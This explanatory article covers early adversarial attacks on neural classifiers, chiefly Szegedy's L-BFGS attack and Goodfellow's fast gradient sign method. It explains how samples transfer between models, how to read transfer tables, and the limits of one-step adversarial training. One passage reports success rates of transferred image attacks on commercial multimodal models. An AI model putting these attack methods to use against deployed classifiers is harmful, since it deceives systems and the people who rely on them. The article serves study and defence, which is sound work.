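# Early adversarial attacks on feed-forward neural networks, and whether they transfer to recurrent and other architectures

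## Adversarial samples, input gradients and the two meanings of transfer

An adversarial sample, also called an adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a trained machine-learning model misclassifies it. The typical case is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier now puts in the wrong category. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Over the next three years, researchers published faster and more precise methods, mostly for image classifiers whose computation runs in one direction from input to output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, then applied these methods to networks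 that process sequences, such as the words of a review. Whether the early attacks "transfer" beyond the models they were built for is two separate questions.

### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel intensities, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability.

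Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for a given input and its correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

A classifier with two inputs and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. With two classes a single score s is enough, and the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w = (3, −2), and take the input x = (0.5, 0.6), which belongs to class 1. Then s = 0.3 and p = 0.57, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 0.55. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is p − 1 = −0.43, and the chain rule turns this into two different gradients:

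- with respect to the weights: −0.43 × x = (−0.21, −0.26)
- with respect to the input: −0.43 × w = (−1.28, 0.85)

Training moves the weights a little way against the weight gradient, with the input fixed, to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by moving the input along the input gradient. Here that means lowering x₁ and raising x₂. Changing each by 0.1 gives s = 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2 and p = 0.45, which flips the label. The attacker needs no new method to compute the input gradient, because backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, also yields it.

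A network with hidden layers can react much more abruptly than this linear example. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained a network with two hidden units to compute the logical AND of its two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. With one input fixed at 1, moving the other from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Both 0.37 and 0.43 round to 0, so the correct output was 0 in both cases.

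### The smallest perturbation

The difference between the adversarial sample and the original input is the perturbation. Writing f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, the general problem is:

minimise ‖z‖ subject to f(x + z) ≠ f(x)

where ‖z‖ is some measure of the size of z. For the linear classifier above there is an exact answer. The boundary between the two labels is the straight line s = 0, and the distance from x to that line is 0.3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.083. Any perturbation slightly longer than that, at right angles to the line, changes the label.

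Deep networks have no such formula. Their decision boundaries are curved, and the loss is non-convex, so an optimiser can stop at a perturbation that is better than any nearby one but not the smallest possible. The label is also hard to optimise directly because it stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative doesn't show which way to change the input. Attack algorithms therefore use a smooth loss instead. Szegedy and colleagues did this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and noted that their procedure would be exact for a convex loss but only approximate for a neural network.

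All the early attacks are approximations of this sort, so a successful attack only puts an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the attack may just be weak.

The answer also depends on how one measures the perturbation's size. For example, an attack might add the perturbation z = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) to a four-pixel image with intensities between 0 and 1.

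| Norm | What it measures | Value for z |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of components changed | 2 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one component | 0.4 |

The three norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, change by 0.1, the L-infinity norm is only 0.1, but the L0 norm is 784 and the L2 norm is 2.8. Some papers divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels to get the root-mean-square change, which is 0.1 here. Others state an L-infinity budget as a fraction such as 8/255, because digital images usually store intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, arguing that none matches human perception perfectly. For text, a natural measure is the number of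 words changed.

### Models, goals and access

In a feed-forward network, each layer depends only on earlier layers, so the computation has no cycles. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a state. The state at step t depends on the current input, the state at step t − 1 and the weights, which are the same at every step. This loop prevents us from applying the chain rule directly. Unfolding removes the loop by rewriting the network with one copy of the recurrent layer per time step.

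Gradient methods also need the model to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a proportionate change in the output. Neural networks and logistic regression meet this requirement, but decision trees do not, because their output can change only when an input crosses a threshold. Text poses a different problem, because even if a recurrent network is differentiable with respect to the vectors that represent words, the attacker can only choose vectors that belong to actual words.

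A sample is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker requires one particular wrong label t. The constraint for a targeted sample is f(x + z) = t, which is harder to satisfy.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither. *The Limitations of Deep Learning*, by Papernot and colleagues, distinguishes five levels of attacker. The strongest has both the network and its training data. The others, from stronger to weaker, have only the network, only similar training data, only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, or only a fixed collection of input-output pairs. The paper's own algorithm requires the network but not its training data. An attacker without the network can train a substitute, a model that imitates the target,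 and make samples on that, but the attack works only if the samples also fool the target.

### Adapting a method and transferring a sample

"Do these attacks transfer to recurrent networks?" could mean either of two things. It could ask about adapting a method: can an attacker with full access to a recurrent network run the crafting algorithm on it? Or it could ask about sample transfer: if the attacker makes a sample on one model, the source, will a different model, the target, misclassify that finished sample too? (Knowledge transfer, the reuse of what one model has learned to train another, is a separate subject.)

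Adapting a method depends on whether the attacker can get useful derivatives from the new model. Sample transfer depends on whether two trained models make errors on the same inputs, and nobody can determine that by inspecting the algorithm. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three degrees of sample transfer: between models of the same general kind, between different machine-learning techniques, and between models that perform different tasks.

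The 2016 work on recurrent networks addresses only whether attacks can be adapted to them. Papernot and colleagues had full access to a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They made it misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71. They did not try the altered reviews on a second model, and they left black-box attacks on recurrent networks to future work. The paper is therefore not evidence that adversarial samples transfer from feed-forward to recurrent networks.

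Conversely, adversarial samples can transfer to a model on which the attacker cannot run a gradient method. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested an ensemble of five different classifiers that decided by vote. They had no algorithm for crafting samples on the ensemble, yet it misclassified 44.14% of the samples they had made on a logistic regression model. That model was one of the five voters, which presumably helped. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, provide a cleaner case. They misled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, with images they had made on other networks. They knew neither its model nor its training data, so they could not have run a gradient method on it.

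Even when an algorithm runs equally well on both models, the adversarial samples it makes on one may not fool the other. Liu and colleagues found that very small perturbations reliably fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly to others.

### How to read a transfer table

Researchers usually report sample transfer as a grid. Liu and colleagues picked 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that five networks all classified correctly. They made untargeted samples on each network and showed them to the others. These are the results for three of the five, with the root-mean-square size of the perturbation on the 0–255 scale:

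| Source | Size | Target: ResNet-152 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 22.83 | 0% | 19% | 11% |
| VGG-16 | 22.51 | 22% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 22.58 | 39% | 19% | 0% |

Each row is a source and each column a target. The diagonal, where both are the same network, shows the white-box results. Each cell gives the share of samples that the target still classified *correctly*, so a low number means strong transfer. Many other tables print the error rate, where a high number means strong transfer. Transfer also depends on which network is the source. GoogLeNet misclassified 89% of the samples made on ResNet-152, but ResNet-152 misclassified only 61% of those made on GoogLeNet.

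The size column matters as much as the percentages. A root-mean-square change can never exceed the largest single change, so an average of over 22 is more than an L-infinity budget of 16/255 would allow. The small perturbations that transferred poorly had a root-mean-square size below 2. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST results show the effect of size even more clearly. When they made samples on one network with an average perturbation size of 0.062 (on the 0–1 scale), another network misclassified 26.2% of them. It misclassified 98% when they enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1.

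Random noise of the same size did not have this effect. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 produced an error rate of 2.8%, hardly above the network's 2.1% on clean test images. A high error rate on clean images, however, can make transfer look stronger than it is. In another of their experiments, a heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the samples made on a different linear classifier, but this was only 1.5 percentage points above its error rate on the unaltered images. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on images that every model classified correctly beforehand.

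Perturbation size can also vary between the rows of a single table. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues matched the perturbations for most of their sources at an average of 11.5% in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. They could not tune their attack on decision trees this way, and its perturbations averaged 1.05%. A low rate in the decision-tree row could therefore reflect the smaller perturbations, so it is weak evidence about trees as sources.

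Transfer rates also depend on the attacker's goal. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that targeted attacks succeeded on the source network about as often as untargeted ones, but that for most models and attack methods the targeted samples had transfer rates of nearly zero. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted sample succeeds if the model chooses any of the 999 wrong ones, and simply degrading the image may be enough. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue on these grounds that a high untargeted rate at 16/255 may reflect general damage to the image rather than a weakness the two models share. They prefer untargeted tests at 4/255 or targeted tests at 16/255. Targeted tests at 4/255 are too hard to be much use, because most attacks score close to 0%. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for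 Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that earlier work commonly used 16/255 and that recent work has shifted to 8/255 and even 4/255. Older and newer rates are therefore often not comparable.

Finally, papers calculate the transfer rate with different denominators. If 80 of 100 samples fool the source, and the target is fooled by 40 of those 80 but none of the other 20, the transfer rate is 40% of all samples or 50% of the samples that fooled the source. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only the samples that fooled the source, while Wang and colleagues count every sample. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports the target's accuracy instead, because a proper success rate often requires clean images that all the targets classify correctly, which makes it awkward to add new targets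 later. Papers on substitute models also differ in how they craft the samples and which images they start from, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found no common practice.

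## The L-BFGS attack of 2013 and the first transfer tables

Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the closest image that a network assigns to a class of the attacker's choice. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class l, they wrote the problem as:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here r is the perturbation. The second condition, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel within the range an image can hold. They then replaced the first condition with a penalty:

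minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is low when the network gives class l a high probability, and the constant c controls how heavily the objective penalizes changes to the image. For a given c, L-BFGS looks for the change r that minimizes the loss plus this penalty. It follows the gradient, corrected by a rough estimate of the curvature from its last few steps. An outer search repeats this for different values of c.

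The two-input classifier from the previous section shows what the outer search is for. Its input had a score of 0.3 and lay 0.083 from the boundary. Minimising the penalty form for three values of c gives:

| c | Size of r | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.22 | unchanged |
| 1.8 | 0.084 | −0.003 | changed |
| 1 | 0.349 | −0.96 | changed |

If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to work. If c is too low, the perturbation is needlessly large. The best value is the largest c that still changes the label, and here it recovers the true distance of 0.083. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the *minimum* c, which fits the opposite convention, where the constant multiplies the loss. Carlini and Wagner describe the aim more clearly, as finding the c that gives the adversarial sample of minimum distance.)

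Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, describe each step of the search for the constant. They multiply the loss by the constant, start it very low and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and a value that works, starting each L-BFGS run from the previous solution to save time.

The search is exact only if the loss is convex, because otherwise L-BFGS can get stuck in a local minimum. Tabacof and Valle add that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model, because the inputs outside one class's region do not form a convex set. Finding the smallest untargeted perturbation would require running the attack once for every wrong class and keeping the smallest result. Tabacof and Valle considered this too much computation for ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes, so they picked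 the wrong class at random.

Even with one target class the attack is slow, because every value of c needs its own optimisation run. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it on a laptop without GPU acceleration, where it took over 4 seconds per image on a small convolutional MNIST network and over 50 seconds on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their own method took 0.11 and 1.1 seconds, and its perturbations were 20% and 4% smaller, so L-BFGS had not found the smallest ones. They wrote that L-BFGS does not scale to large datasets, and gave no times for it on ImageNet networks.

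Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial samples into the training data of a small MNIST network and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) later said that the computation needed to generate samples with L-BFGS had made it difficult to experiment extensively with this defence.

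### Six models on the same digits

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made samples on one model and tried them on another before Szegedy and colleagues did. They presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013 and posted it online later. They disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords, using gradient descent against support vector machines and small neural networks. In one scenario, the attacker could not see the target and trained a surrogate of the same type on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target. Samples made on the surrogate evaded the target almost as often as those made with full knowledge of it. Szegedy and colleagues added a grid of different architectures, tested with image perturbations that people could hardly see.

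They trained six models on MNIST:

- three linear softmax classifiers with increasing weight decay λ, called FC10(10⁻⁴), FC10(10⁻²) and FC10(1)
- two sigmoid networks with two hidden layers each, FC100-100-10 and FC200-200-10, where the numbers are layer sizes
- AE400-10, a softmax classifier on top of a 400-unit autoencoder, a layer that had learned to reconstruct its input and that they did not adjust further for classification

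For each model, Szegedy et al. altered the training images until the model misclassified all of them, then tested the other models on those images. The entries below are error rates, and size is the root-mean-square change per pixel. Any wrong label counts as an error, even though the attack aims at a particular class.

| Source | Size | Target: FC10(10⁻⁴) | Target: FC100-100-10 | Target: FC200-200-10 | Target: AE400-10 |
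|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10(10⁻⁴) | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| FC10(10⁻²) | 0.1 | 87.1% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| FC10(1) | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| FC100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| FC200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| AE400-10 | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered images | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

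Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial samples tend to stay hard for models with different hyperparameters. The transfer table supports this in that almost every entry is well above the noise row, but many entries are small. For example, samples made on FC100-100-10 caused an error rate of only 6.6% on FC200-200-10, which has the same design but wider layers.

Surprisingly, the high error rates on the sigmoid networks, 47% and 48%, came from samples made on FC10(1), a poor classifier that gets 20% of clean test images wrong. However, those samples had more than twice the distortion of the ones made on the sigmoid networks. Across the three linear sources, the error on FC100-100-10 climbs from 2% to 35.9% to 48.1% as the distortion rises from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14. Weight decay rises along with distortion, so the table doesn't separate their effects or show that heavily regularised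 linear models make the best sources.

Distortion size does not fully explain transfer either. The autoencoder's samples were more distorted than those of FC200-200-10 but caused fewer errors on FC100-100-10 (9.4% against 20.3%). Transfer between the two sigmoid networks was also uneven, with an error rate of 20.3% from FC200-200-10 to FC100-100-10 and 6.6% in the other direction. The samples from FC200-200-10 had about 12% more distortion, but it is unclear from the table whether that is why they transferred better.

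### Training on the other half of the data

All six models had been trained on the same images, so their shared errors might have come from quirks of that set. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained FC100-100-10 and a differently shaped network, FC123-456-10, on the first half, and FC100-100-10′, which had the same layers as FC100-100-10, on the second. This time they altered test images, which none of the three networks had seen. All three had an error rate of about 2% on clean test images.

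They then enlarged each perturbation to a size of 0.1 without changing its direction, and tested again. (They call this an average increase of 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about 67%.)

| Source | Target | Target's training images | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC100-100-10 | FC123-456-10 | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| FC123-456-10 | FC100-100-10 | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
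| FC100-100-10 | FC100-100-10′ | other half | 5.9% | 43% |
| FC123-456-10 | FC100-100-10′ | other half | 5.1% | 22% |
| FC100-100-10′ | FC100-100-10 | other half | 8.2% | 27% |
| FC100-100-10′ | FC123-456-10 | other half | 8.2% | 50% |

Gaussian noise of either size gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.8%. Adversarial samples tested on a network trained on the other half of the data added only about 3 to 6 percentage points to the normal error rate at their original size, but 20 to 48 points after enlargement. This is good evidence that the shared errors don't depend on the networks having trained on the same images. Training on the same images also clearly helps transfer. At a size of 0.1, transfer within the same half was nearly complete, while transfer to the other half never exceeded 50%.

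### Why the smallest perturbations transfer weakly

An attack that minimises the perturbation stops as soon as the source model changes its label, so the sample ends up just past that model's decision boundary. Another model's boundary will be in a slightly different place, and the sample may not cross it.

The two-input example shows this too. Suppose a second classifier has weights (3, −1.5) instead of (3, −2). It gives the same input a score of 0.6. The smallest perturbation that flips the first classifier's label, of length 0.084, lowers the second classifier's score only to 0.32, so its label stays the same. A step of 0.2 in the same direction flips both labels.

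*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) later turned this into a distinction between two kinds of attack. Minimum-distance attacks, such as Szegedy and colleagues', look for the smallest change that causes an error. Maximum-confidence attacks limit the size of the change and, within that limit, make the source model as confident as possible in a wrong answer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues used the second kind in their transfer experiments because it transfers better, although it requires larger changes. Biggio and colleagues had already preferred it because a defender can stop a sample that barely crosses the boundary by moving the decision threshold slightly. *TREND* (2020) found the same trade-off with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has a setting for the confidence of the wrong answer. Samples made at the lowest setting transferred poorly, and raising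 it improved transfer but made the perturbations larger.

Larger perturbations also transfer better between much bigger models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the transfer rate between ImageNet networks rose with perturbation size for every attack it tested. It counted only samples that had fooled the source network, so the increase was not simply due to the attacks fooling the source more often. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) measured a targeted attack on three commercial models that accept images, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack's average success rate was 4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255, though 32/255 is well beyond what researchers usually treat as imperceptible.

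*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found an exception in tests on medical images, where black-box success hardly changed as the perturbation grew from 2/255 to 32/255. It stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Perhaps success increases only at perturbations smaller than 2/255, which would explain the flat curve but not why the convolutional networks level off so far below 100%.

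Comparing attacks at a single perturbation size can therefore mislead. A large budget can hide differences altogether. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues reached a 100% untargeted success rate in every setting they tried against purification, a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) argues for comparing attacks along the whole curve of success against visibility. At the same budget, an attack that transfers well may be more visible than a weaker one, but it can match the weaker attack's success rate with a smaller budget and so be harder to see. Szegedy and colleagues' results at two sizes give two points on such a curve.

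### How far the 2013 evidence reaches

Both tables come from small, non-convolutional models on MNIST. Each row reports a single trained network, with no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary. Szegedy and colleagues had no results for convolutional networks on MNIST, but they did attack AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and made it label a variety of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, about a tenth of the typical MNIST figure. They also attacked a classifier built on a network with about a billion parameters that had been trained on unlabeled YouTube images.

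These results show that the attack works on large networks, but they aren't evidence of transfer, because the paper gives no transfer rates for either network. Its only comment on transfer for these networks is that first qualitative experiments with AlexNet gave reason to believe convolutional networks might behave similarly.

### The rare-pockets conjecture

It was unclear how a network could classify over 98% of new digits correctly and yet have an error right next to every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial samples occupy "pockets" of very low probability. Ordinary test images almost never fall into a pocket, and random sampling around an image rarely finds one, but there is one close to virtually every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which occur in every interval, however short, although a number drawn at random from the interval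 is almost certain to be irrational. They acknowledged that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial samples occur.

In their noise experiments, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits barely readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 made it misclassify every digit.

The comparison with rational numbers can't be literally true, however. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. The pockets therefore have some volume, and Szegedy and colleagues' data suggest that they are not especially thin. When they enlarged the perturbations by about two-thirds, the source networks still misclassified 100% of the samples, so the errors continued well past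 the point where they began.

Tabacof and Valle tested this directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three models (a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network), added random noise to each image 100 times, and checked whether the label changed. They needed considerably stronger noise to get completely out of the adversarial region than the perturbation used to enter it. The adversarial regions are therefore not isolated points, though they are less stable than the regions around the correctly classified originals. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets conjecture in 2014 and argued that the networks' largely linear behaviour caused adversarial examples.

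### The layer-by-layer bound

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a way to measure a network's instability without attacking it. They used the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can magnify a change in its input. For layer k, it is a number L_k such that, for every x and r:

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖

where φ_k is the computation in that layer. For a layer of the form max(0, Wx + b), the input change r first becomes Wr, whose length is at most ‖W‖‖r‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W (the most that W can stretch any vector). Setting negative values to 0 can't push two outputs further apart, so L_k is at most ‖W‖. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, can't push them apart either. A change that passes through the whole network grows at most by the product of the layers' constants.

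Szegedy et al. calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Because every bound is above 1, instability can arise from the first layer on. The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000.

A bound that large guarantees very little. If the correct class leads every other class by a margin of M in the raw scores, no perturbation shorter than M/(√2 × L) can change the label, where L is the bound for the whole network. With M = 10 and L = 790,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. A small bound proves that there are no adversarial samples nearby, but Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large one doesn't prove that there are any, because perhaps no real input is stretched by the maximum at every layer. They suggested penalising the bounds during training.

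They also said that this analysis does not attempt to explain why adversarial samples transfer to networks with other hyperparameters or training sets. The bound is computed from one network's weights and limits how far the output can move, whereas transfer depends on whether two networks are sensitive to changes in the same direction. Two networks could have identical bounds and share no adversarial samples.

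## The fast gradient sign method of 2014

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial samples exist because neural networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, and a linear model with many inputs is easily fooled by changes too small to notice. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats the network as if it were linear and changes the input in a single step, which takes much less computation than earlier attacks.

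### A linear model with many inputs

Take a model that scores an input x by the dot product w·x, where w is the list of weights. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each component by at most ε, which is an L-infinity budget. The change in score is a sum of separate terms, one per component, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. That means adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative, or η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by:

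w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the score changes by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the correct class had a score of 2, and so a probability of 0.88, lowering the score by 3.92 would reduce the probability to 0.13. Random noise of the same size has little effect. If all the weights have the same size and a coin flip decides the sign of each pixel's change, the 784 terms of ±0.005 mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Lowering the score by that much would reduce the probability only to 0.87.

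The perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε regardless of the number of inputs, n, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that 8-bit images discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the intensity range, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. A linear classifier still does, because its score adds up the effects of the changes to every input.

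This argument has two gaps. First, the effect grows in proportion to n only if the average weight stays about the same size, and it wouldn't grow at all if the average weight shrank in proportion to 1/n. Second, the importance of a large change depends on the original score. An image that matched the signs of the weights as closely as η does would have an enormous score, and a change of 3.92 wouldn't flip it. The argument therefore depends on natural images lining up only loosely with the weights, which has to be checked empirically.

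### From a linear score to a deep network's loss

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its loss J has a gradient at each input. For a small perturbation:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

The gradient now plays the part of w, and the same reasoning gives the attack:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

In the two-input example from the first section, the input gradient was (−1.28, 0.85). FGSM with ε = 0.1 uses only the signs, so it lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, the same change that flipped the label. The basic method is untargeted. A targeted version computes the loss for the class the attacker wants and steps against the sign of its gradient to lower that loss.

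The fast gradient sign method needs only one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its derivative with respect to every pixel. Because ε is fixed in advance, the formula then gives the step directly. L-BFGS needs many such passes for each image.

For logistic regression, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more than the FGSM step. The score is linear in the input, so the gradient has the same signs everywhere, and the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM samples with ε = 0.25. With more than two classes, the step is no longer guaranteed to be optimal even for a linear softmax classifier, because a single perturbation usually can't align with the weight vectors of all the classes.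 In a deep network the gradient also changes from point to point, so signs that are right at the original image may be wrong a distance ε away.

FGSM is less precise and less reliable than L-BFGS. It moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative by the full ε, including pixels that hardly affect the loss, rather than searching for the smallest perturbation, and it can't correct a step that fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an error rate of 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet, for values of ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Increasing ε 16-fold therefore made the attack hardly more successful, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes farther away.

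### Results on three datasets

The paper's best-known illustration uses GoogLeNet, which gave a photograph the label "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This is one image, however, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet. The measured rates come from smaller datasets:

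| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on FGSM samples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near one particular point.

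An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full intensity range, so the changes are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. An ε of 0.25 is also about four times the root-mean-square change that Szegedy and colleagues needed to make their sigmoid networks misclassify every digit. The networks differ, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much more distortion FGSM adds in exchange for its speed. On CIFAR-10, the preprocessing left pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

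### Training on one-step samples

A cheap attack made it practical to produce new adversarial samples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ))

They recomputed the second term as the weights changed, so the network always trained against an attack on its current weights. The error rate of a maxout network on FGSM samples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified a sample, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

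Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits. It reduced the error of a maxout network with dropout (the random removal of units during training) from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had 1.14% error with ordinary training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training. Training on random noise did not protect the network against FGSM samples. Its error on them was 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted ε at random at each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was uniform between −ε and ε. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because noise with random signs rarely changes the score enough for the network to learn from it.

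For logistic regression with labels y = ±1, one can write out what this training does. The worst perturbation reduces the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on the altered input is:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where b is a constant the model learns along with its weights. (The paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for y = 1.) This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Here, though, the penalty sits inside the logarithm and fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, whereas weight decay keeps pushing. On MNIST, an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left a maxout network stuck at over 5% error on its own training data, while adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25.

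### The limits of one-step training

Resistance to FGSM turned out to be a poor sign of resistance to anything stronger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network, Inception v3, on one-step samples that targeted the class it considered least likely. They then tested it against that attack and against iterated versions, which take many small steps. These are the shares of images classified correctly, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale for the altered ones:

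| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterated steps that raise the loss | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training removed nearly all of the damage from one-step samples and essentially none of the damage from iterated ones.

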